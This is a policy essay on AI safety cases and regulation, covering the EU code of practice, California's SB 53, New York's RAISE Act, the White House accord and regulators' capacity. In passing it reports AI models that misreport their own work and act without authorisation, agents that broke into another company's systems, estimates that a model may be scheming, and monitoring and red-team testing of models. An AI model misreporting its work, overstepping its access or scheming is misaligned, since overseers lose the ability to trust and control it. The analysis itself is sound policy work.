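OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra probably rested on how staff judged the alignment test results, rather than on a pass mark set in advance. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which could suggest a fixed standard. However, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain also spoke of "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. OpenAI had to weigh the new model's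 greater persistence on difficult tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. A pass mark may have existed, but the published interviews do not mention one.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI gave up by cancelling the release, and withholding a faulty product is weaker evidence of restraint than withholding a good one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. He has a point, since few customers want software that misreports its own work. OpenAI also hopes to train the same underlying model further and release something better.

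### Greenblatt's forecast

Ryan Greenblatt predicted much of this in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025). He uses "high-assurance safety case" to mean an auditable argument that an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. As a rough standard, he suggests that a company should add less than 0.25% to that risk over its whole lifetime. He thinks a company has less than a 20% chance of succeeding in making such a case if, within four years, it builds a system that can outperform top human experts at virtually all mental work.

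One of his reasons is security. The company would have to protect the model's weights against the best-resourced hacking operations of the most capable states, and he thinks no AI company is likely to manage this in that time. His other reason is that the model might be scheming. He gives about a 15% chance that all the evidence about a model would look favourable, and even then he would put the probability of scheming at around 3%. The company would then need further evidence strong enough to cut the risk about twelvefold.

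Restrictions and monitoring might supply that evidence, but he sees perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction in risk is infeasible at a cost a competitive company could bear. A tenfold reduction would also leave the risk at 0.3%, slightly above his limit. Earlier AI systems could help with the research, and on an optimistic estimate might add the equivalent of six years of work. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own safety cases.

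He also expected companies to go ahead anyway. A pause long enough to produce such a case would last many years and end a company's position at the frontier. He did not want even the more responsible companies to pause in most such circumstances, because they could use their own systems to reduce the danger from everyone else's. He thought companies would probably continue at an estimated 5% risk of existential catastrophe per year, and that some might stop if their leaders believed the risk was above 50%.

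His four years run until January 2029 and nobody has announced such a system, so the forecast is still open. Events so far mostly support him. OpenAI adopted safety cases while conceding they are not yet rigorous, and Anthropic dropped the promise some people had counted on. The pauses lasted between 11 days and six weeks, which is consistent with his view that companies would delay only briefly for safety.

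Greenblatt was too pessimistic about some things. He worried that people were building tests whose results would not change anyone's actions, but OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. He also wrote that basically no company was showing much public interest in coordination, but by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development, and the two companies were planning a joint standards body with Google. He had acknowledged that a clear warning might change attitudes, and OpenAI tightened its rules soon after its agents broke into another company's systems.

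His argument about competition has held up best, and OpenAI now makes a version of it. The company complains that its pause put it at a disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, have therefore proposed common limits on capability. Each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models exceeded a limit (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)). Like Google DeepMind's framework, the proposal would use a fixed threshold to trigger a safety argument, but it would apply to all companies.

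They favour setting the limits using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the improvement that comes from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more capable without coming closer to the limit. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, and that the company has not said who would enforce the limits.

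## What the laws and proposed laws require

A company can rewrite its own safety rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it weakened its promise to pause. The European Union, California and New York have made some rules of this kind legally binding. Their laws mainly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the EU has a code that also requires developers to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the core of a safety case.

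The table sorts the main duties by type. The last three rows cover an accord that President Trump signed with six technology executives, a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, and the capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed, none of which has legal force.

| Law or proposal | Prescribed steps | Disclosure | Management-based duties | Duty to justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Test the model by attacking it; report serious incidents | Send officials a report on each model | Write and follow a safety framework | Explain why the remaining risk is acceptable |
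| California's SB 53 | Report critical incidents within 15 days; give staff an anonymous channel | Publish the framework and a report on each model | Write and follow a safety framework | None for the risk itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report incidents within 72 hours | Publish the framework | Write and follow a safety framework | None |
| White House accord | Engage an outside auditor; appoint a board committee | Report to that committee | Run internal controls | None |
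| Anthropic's draft bill | Admit registered evaluators; report major incidents | Publish safety plans and model reports | Test for serious risks | None reported |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | None | None | None | Show that safeguards are sufficient at each limit |

### Europe's code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable or what evidence would be enough.

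The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. The report must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". It must also describe the company's safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which are much the same as known defeaters in a safety case.

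This is most of a safety case, but the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree. The burden of proof therefore shifts only partly to the developer. The developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable, but officials have to act to stop the release.

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with Article 55 of the AI Act, and doing so could be just as demanding as following the code.

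### California and New York

California relies more on companies' own rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally.

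One of the ten is how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model. The developer must therefore describe how it judges adequacy, but nobody outside the company has to agree with its judgement. The word "justification" appears in only two of the developer's duties, which cover material changes to its framework and anything it redacts from a published document.

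The developer must publish a transparency report before or at release. Some of its contents are easy to check off, such as the release date and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

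SB 53 defines the harm in question, whereas DeepMind's reviewers had to supply their own definition. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the definition covers cyberattacks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the fictitious hospital example, a person directs the model, so the attack would probably fall outside the definition even if more than 50 patients died.

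The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments limited certain categories of incident to those that result in harm. This will reduce the number of reports, but the state will learn less from near misses, which are far more common than disasters.

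New York came closer to requiring adequate safeguards. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court would have had to decide whether a model was safe enough, and a developer would have needed something like a safety case to defend itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 closely and omits the ban.

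### How OpenAI maps its practice to these duties

OpenAI uses its 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, both as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The table lists some of the document's commitments and shows whether an auditor could find a breach of each.

| Subject | OpenAI's commitment | Could an auditor find a breach? |
|---|---|---|
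| Thresholds | Three tiers of capability for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control | Only if OpenAI ignored evidence that plainly met a tier |
| Acceptable risk | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" | Only if OpenAI had itself judged the risk too high |
| Justification | A document on why the risk is acceptable and when that might change | Yes, if the document is missing |
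| Outside experts | OpenAI "may solicit" their input | No |
| Model reports | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | Yes |
| The framework itself | An assessment at least every 12 months; publication of material changes within 30 days | Yes |

A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a good choice, because a baseline that included last year's models would make each new model look safer than it is.

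OpenAI does not list the safeguards that each tier requires. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it does not quantify acceptable risk. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had made this judgement, but she would have to assess the argument herself to say that it was wrong. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and doubts that testing before release is the best way to deal with it.

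OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. At least within the company, this puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, as a safety case would.

OpenAI's commitment to document a justification closely follows the wording of the EU code. SB 53 contains no such duty, but it penalises developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. Because OpenAI made the commitment in the document it uses as its Californian framework, California seems able to enforce this European duty. OpenAI would breach its framework if it released a covered model without writing the justification.

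OpenAI keeps its older Preparedness Framework as a separate document, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires, and does not name it as its framework under SB 53. A broken promise in it would therefore be harder to punish. This is convenient for OpenAI, but it may also do some good, because a company can try out a demanding rule without risking a fine if it later has to change it.

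### Adherence and adequacy

A promise is much easier to enforce than a standard of safety. An adherence auditor compares a written commitment with records of the company's actions. She doesn't need to predict how a model will behave, and a second auditor would usually reach the same result. The company can hardly complain that the rule was unclear or unreasonable, because it wrote the rule. Courts also have long experience of deciding whether people kept their promises. Judging adequacy, by contrast, requires deciding how much risk the public should bear and then estimating whether a new kind of system stays below that level.

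Adherence audits would catch some serious failures, such as OpenAI's delay in stopping its training run in September 2026. If the company's framework had included its 30-minute rule for serious alerts, and the rule had covered that run, an auditor could have established the breach from the logs alone.

But an adherence audit can only be as demanding as the framework. Suppose one developer makes 20 precise commitments and keeps 19, while another makes five vague ones and keeps them all. Only the first has broken the law, although it is very probably safer. After a few years, the first company's lawyers would advise it to promise less.

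Under SB 53, a developer may also comply by lowering its own standard and meeting the new one. It has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so customers, journalists and rivals can object, but it does not need the state's approval. The legislature seems to have relied on publicity to keep frameworks demanding. Publicity has had some effect on Anthropic, which revised its risk reports after METR's criticism, but Anthropic had invited that criticism.

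An auditor checking for adherence would also have passed most of the weak evidence in the DeepMind and Anthropic cases, because nine versions of one test would count as nine tests.

Auditors need supervision as well. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits and would give the public a way to report misconduct. It did not become law that year.

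### False statements and weak arguments

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were both reasonable and made in good faith. The California State Assembly's analysis lists this exemption among the amendments.

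No court seems to have interpreted these words yet, but some cases look fairly clear.

| What a large developer publishes | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| "Staff answer every serious alert within 30 minutes", although managers know they often take hours | A violation |
| The same claim by managers who believe it but never looked at the logs | Probably a violation, because the belief was not reasonable |
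| The same claim after a careful check that missed a few cases | No violation |
| Accurate test results and a weak argument that they prove the model safe | No violation, unless the document misleads by leaving out a known defeater |

The last row matters most for safety cases. A developer in California would be unlikely to pay a penalty merely because its argument was weak, provided it made the argument honestly, stated the facts correctly and followed its framework. The EU is stricter because the Commission can fine a provider that infringes the AI Act intentionally or negligently. A careless justification could therefore lead to a fine even if everyone who wrote it believed it, though a careful one that later proved wrong probably would not.

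California's leniency is defensible. If developers were penalized for every weak argument, they would have good reason to hide their doubts, and a safety case is of little use to a reviewer unless it lists those doubts. But a weak argument should still have some consequence. Under Britain's offshore regulations, an operator cannot run an installation until the regulator accepts its safety case. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, so a developer can still release a model whose safety argument is weak.

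A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the rule on false statements gives companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, but large developers still have to publish frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, though they can keep these vague.

### Penalties and signatures

The highest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version, according to the Assembly's analysis. Only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing it. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

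For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which the company takes in every 26 minutes. A one-week delay to a model that brings in 5% of its revenue would cost it about $19 million in sales. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, a $1 million penalty would seldom make an otherwise unprofitable safeguard profitable. The Attorney General may be able to count several violations in one episode, and bad publicity could cost more than the fine, but the financial incentive to obey SB 53 is still weak.

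The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can do this after release, which works for a model that runs on the provider's servers but not for one that people have already downloaded.

None of these laws requires a named person to sign a statement that the remaining risk is acceptable, as someone in the British Ministry of Defence must. OpenAI makes one company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with SB 53 and another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. On the decision to accept the risk, OpenAI writes only that a model "may be approved" if the risk is acceptable, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

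American financial law offers a model for requiring executives to sign safety cases personally. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company have had to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A similar requirement would be easy to enforce for the facts in a safety case but harder for the conclusion, because an executive could always say she had found the argument convincing. Having to sign the conclusion might still lead her to ask more questions first.

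SB 53 does more for the people who write safety cases than for those who approve them. A developer may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to managers. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must normally pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished her anyway. This is the only place where SB 53 explicitly puts the burden of proof on the developer.

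### A safety case as evidence in court

Someone harmed by an AI model could sue the developer for negligence whatever the safety laws require, since SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies in place. The court would then ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care. American judges often explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

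B < P × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking the identity of customers who ask about network intrusion would cost $2 million a year. The checks would cut the yearly chance of a $200 million attack on a hospital from 3% to 1%, preventing an expected loss of $4 million a year (0.02 × $200 million). By this test, a developer that skipped the checks would be negligent. Under ALARP, it might have to make them even if they cost $6 million a year.

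A good safety case would contain estimates much like these, or at least the reasons for leaving a precaution out. It could help the developer by showing what the developer had tested, which defeaters it had considered and why it thought the remaining risk was small. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar point about outside audits. It expects them to help courts distinguish recklessness or negligence from a true accident or a blind spot in existing best practice.

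The safety case could help the victim more than the company. Under the American rules of evidence, a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it. If the company offers its safety case as proof that the model was safe, the plaintiff can object that it is hearsay, and the company may have to call its engineers to testify. The company could more easily use the document to show what it knew and believed at the time.

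*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981) concerned a person burned in a Ford Pinto. There was evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and put off inexpensive changes to save money. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. A jury might similarly punish a developer that recorded a defeater and released the model without answering it.

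This could make safety cases less candid. A developer that fears a lawsuit may record fewer doubts, or discuss them only with its lawyers. But leaving out a doubt is also risky, because an employee's messages might later reveal that people knew about it. American courts already don't allow repairs made after an accident to be used as proof of negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. Legislators could give similar protection to defeaters that a developer recorded and acted on before release.

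SB 813, another California bill from 2025, went much further in protecting developers. It would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Under an early version, a developer with a certificate would have had a defence against claims for injury or property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to submit to outside review, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The bill did not pass that year.

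By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to remain liable for the harm they cause even when they have followed every safety rule, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A developer that knows of a danger missing from the regulator's checklist would then still have a financial reason to address it.

### The White House accord

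On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement. Some accounts call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and others the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both names are halves of its full title, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

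The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each will monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The auditor will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

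This requires slightly more of an auditor than checking adherence on paper. She would have to find out whether a monitor catches what it is supposed to catch, but not whether the controls are sufficient. She might well have discovered before September that OpenAI's automatic stop did not work as staff expected. The accord does not create a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could get good reports for very different levels of safety.

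The accord is voluntary, but breaking it might have legal consequences. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. It also raises two questions that the accord leaves open: who would decide whether controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action.

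Courts might eventually treat the four layers as normal industry practice, as Cato also suggests, even for companies that did not sign. But compliance would not necessarily protect a company. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

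### Who would have to prove what

Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 on government review of frontier models before release. The order allows 30 days, down from 90 in a draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, so 30 days would be short for a similar review unless officials had seen earlier versions.

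Anthropic's draft federal bill would require outside review of AI developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each company and would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists.

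The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. To block the model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

Under this bill, the burden of proof would remain with the government, which is nearly the opposite of a safety-case regime. A developer could release a model of unknown safety unless someone could show a judge that it was about to do great harm. The bill addresses a real concern by protecting companies from arbitrary officials, but it would work badly for a model whose dangers are unknown. Evaluators inside the company could help by finding the evidence a judge would need.

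Amodei (2026) has since proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would have five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a link between the pace of development and the state of safety. InfoCom reports that under the fifth element, the government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Officials could then act because safeguards were inadequate, without waiting until a catastrophe was imminent.

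His speed limit, by contrast, is a simple prescribed step. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones, and an inspector could check this by comparing dates. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The two proposals seem to conflict, unless the draft has changed. The difference matters because much of the binding American law on frontier safety so far comes from states.

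Some critics find these requirements too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban would remove the need to judge safety arguments about such systems, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covered.

Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November 2026 is the closest of these to a safety-case regime, because a company would have to justify its safeguards at each capability limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports the proposal's view that the first limit should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Monitoring is a sensible place to start, because most other safeguards during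 training depend on it, and a reviewer could test it by planting misbehaviour and counting how much the monitors caught.

But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would have the burden of proof, but nobody would yet have the job of deciding whether they had met it.

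## Whether regulators can assess the arguments

A government would most likely assign the job of judging developers' safety cases to an office that already tests AI models or enforces AI law. None of these offices has both the expertise and the legal power to do it. Britain has a strong technical team but no authority over developers. The European Union has that authority, but its team is small. The United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has little expertise or legal power.

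### The offices that exist now

The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million. The institute's testers are good at finding faults. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that they needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

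But the AI Security Institute cannot make a developer submit a model or fix a fault, and it isn't asking for that power. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. According to Mondaq, a parliamentary committee wants to give the institute a basis in law.

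Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office, unlike the British institute, has been able to demand information from developers and, where necessary, access to their models. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that the office employs more than 140 people, but only a little over 40 work in its safety unit. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, 71 people work in the two units that enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and about 40 more posts are expected in 2027. A panel of 60 outside experts will support the staff.

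Those 71 people must also handle copyright policies, summaries of training data and complaints from the public. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The American office is the weakest of the three. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year government loan, which brings this year's total to $15 million. It reports that the British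 institute has more than three times as many staff, so the American office probably employs a few dozen people.

Some of those people are very able, but neither the federal government nor the companies have to listen to them. In June 2026 the government put two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls a few days after their launch. The centre seems to have tested Mythos beforehand, but Transformer found little sign that its results affected the decision.

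The White House has since planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. This might give their findings more weight, but it would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a finding had changed for political reasons, especially while the centre publishes nothing. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office mentioned reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop publishing.

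Many of the documents that American law requires go to state offices. In California, they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. In New York, they will go to a new office inside the state's financial regulator, which has long experience of examining companies. Neither office can block a model for having a weak safety argument, so neither has had to employ people who could judge such arguments.

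### Nuclear reactors

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is well equipped to review safety cases. It employs over 600 people, including specialists in subjects such as reactor physics and structural engineering, and recovers nearly all its costs from the industry. A company with a new reactor design can ask ONR to assess it before anyone has chosen a site. ONR took from 2007 to 2012 to assess the French EPR design and from 2017 to 2022 to assess the Chinese HPR1000. Even with that much time, its inspectors examine only a sample of the safety case, chosen according to risk.

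A five-year review is tolerable for a reactor that should run for 60 years, and the operator can build several to the same design. An AI model might be out of date before even a much shorter review had finished.

Nuclear developers still find the system slow. In November 2025 a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton criticised excessive documentation and a culture that put process ahead of results. ONR welcomed the review. It had already asked companies in its guidance to keep their safety cases in proportion to the hazard, which suggests that asking for shorter documents isn't enough. A company that fears a refusal will probably add another report, because the report costs less than the delay. AI developers may be more likely to do this, since their models can write a thousand pages overnight, and the regulator's staff would have to decide which pages mattered.

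### Tall buildings

The Building Safety Regulator shows what can happen when a new regulator starts work without enough specialists. Parliament created it after the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. Since October 2023, developers have needed its approval before they begin building a residential tower in England. It aimed to decide on applications for new buildings within 12 weeks, but in 2025 developers often waited more than six months.

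This backlog arose in the regulator's work checking whether plans comply with building regulations, although people sometimes cite it against safety cases. The regulator assesses safety cases separately, for towers that people already live in. It began calling those cases in only in April 2024 and intended to work through them over about five years, while residents stay in their homes.

The backlog is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to judge an argument. It shows that when companies need permission to proceed, a shortage of specialists creates a queue, and many incomplete applications make it longer. Slow assessment of occupied towers does not delay building work, but residents may be living with a danger that nobody has examined. A regulator of frontier AI would likewise have to choose between making developers queue for its decision and letting them release models during the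 review, which would leave the public bearing the risk until the review ended.

### Review time and release dates

Frontier developers release models much faster than builders put up towers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. On the capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the lead changed about every seven weeks in 2026. At that rate, it would have changed almost twice during the three months that outsiders spent on Google DeepMind's safety case.

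Some proposals would allow much less time. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that developers share each frontier model with a new standards body up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral.

| Work | Time |
|---|---|
| ONR's assessment of a reactor design | About five years |
| Approval to build a residential tower in England | 12 weeks in theory, often over six months in 2025 |
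| Outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case | Three months, part-time |
| Review before release under Hassabis's plan | Up to 30 days |
| The UK institute's report on Anthropic's first Mythos model | Six days after the announcement |

The last figure is for testing a model, which is different from assessing an argument. The institute already had a simulated 32-step network attack, and Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts. A reviewer of a safety case has to ask whether that was the right attack to simulate and what three successes in ten mean for a real network. Answering those questions takes longer than running the test, and the reviewer can't prepare all of the work in advance.

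Still, three months overstates the problem, because DeepMind's six reviewers worked only about a day a week, or 78 working days in total (6 × 13). Working full time, they could have finished in 13 working days, or just under three weeks, which is within Hassabis's 30 days. This estimate is optimistic because some of the time goes on waiting for the developer's answers or running new tests, and extra hours do not speed that up.

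The number of reviewers needed also looks manageable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each release six models a year and write three safety cases for each model, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That makes 90 cases a year. Reviewing them at four person-months each would take 360 person-months, or 36 reviewers who each spend ten months a year on the work. The EU's safety unit would be just large enough, but almost nobody in it would have time for anything else. If a second team independently reviewed every case, the regulator would need 72 reviewers, one more than the two EU units employ between them.

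Reviewers could save much of this effort by not starting again with every model. A developer that protects all its models in the same way could submit the argument about security once and then report only what had changed. If two-thirds of each case carried over, 12 reviewers could do the work of 36. But reviewers might not notice that a model's new ability had undermined an old argument, so the developer would have to explain why each part it reused still held.

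Money is a smaller obstacle than recruitment. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, 36 reviewers would cost about $11 million, slightly more than the American centre's annual allocation but very little for the industry. However, the reviewers could earn more at the companies they would be reviewing. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made this point to Congress, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He hopes that talented people will join the government for limited "tours of duty". That would bring in more reviewers, but those who expect to go back to a developer in two years have a reason to be lenient with it.

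A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would give the centre $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

### What a reviewer has to see

How much a reviewer has to see depends on the argument. For an inability argument, she needs access to the model with its safeguards switched off. If the developer relies on monitoring instead, she needs to know what the monitors missed.

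The final result of a test is seldom enough to judge an AI agent. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only whether an agent had, for instance, booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a huge mistake that only a record of every step would show. Such records may contain customers' private information or reveal how the company trains its models. A regulator can read them on the company's premises or use staff with security clearance, but the public then has to trust the regulator's summary.

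Britain's institute depends on developers' goodwill for all of this. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time a developer had kept a major model from it. The Financial Times broke the story, which The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays. Comparable American organisations did get access. If CAISI was one of them, its findings are not public.

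According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, so the institute could have tested it after launch. But Fable's safeguards block some of the most dangerous tasks in biology and computer security, which are the ones a tester would most want to try. The institute would have learned how well the safeguards worked, but less about what the model could do without them.

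The institute's director told Parliament that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from the institute until American officials had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). It reversed the request after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). In October Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

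One withheld model does not prove that voluntary testing has failed, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. But a safety-case regime can't rely on voluntary testing, because the developer with the weakest argument has the most to gain from withholding its model. A law that made release conditional on access for testing would help, but it could not fully protect Britain. The June export controls showed that the US government can cut off foreign users of American models almost overnight.

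The EU's legal power also has a gap. The lawyer Huijts argues that the AI Act generally doesn't cover models that a company uses only for its own research, or tests it runs before a model reaches the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in such tests. The AI Security Institute now says risks are emerging earlier, during development. A regulator whose powers begin at release would therefore be too late to address some of the most serious risks, however good its reviewers were.

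### Licensed auditors

If governments can't hire enough reviewers, they could license private ones. A draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, another member of Congress, would have the American centre license independent organisations to audit models. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The White House's new task force on AI is considering a similar arrangement, in which auditors report to the company's board and the government can check compliance itself (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

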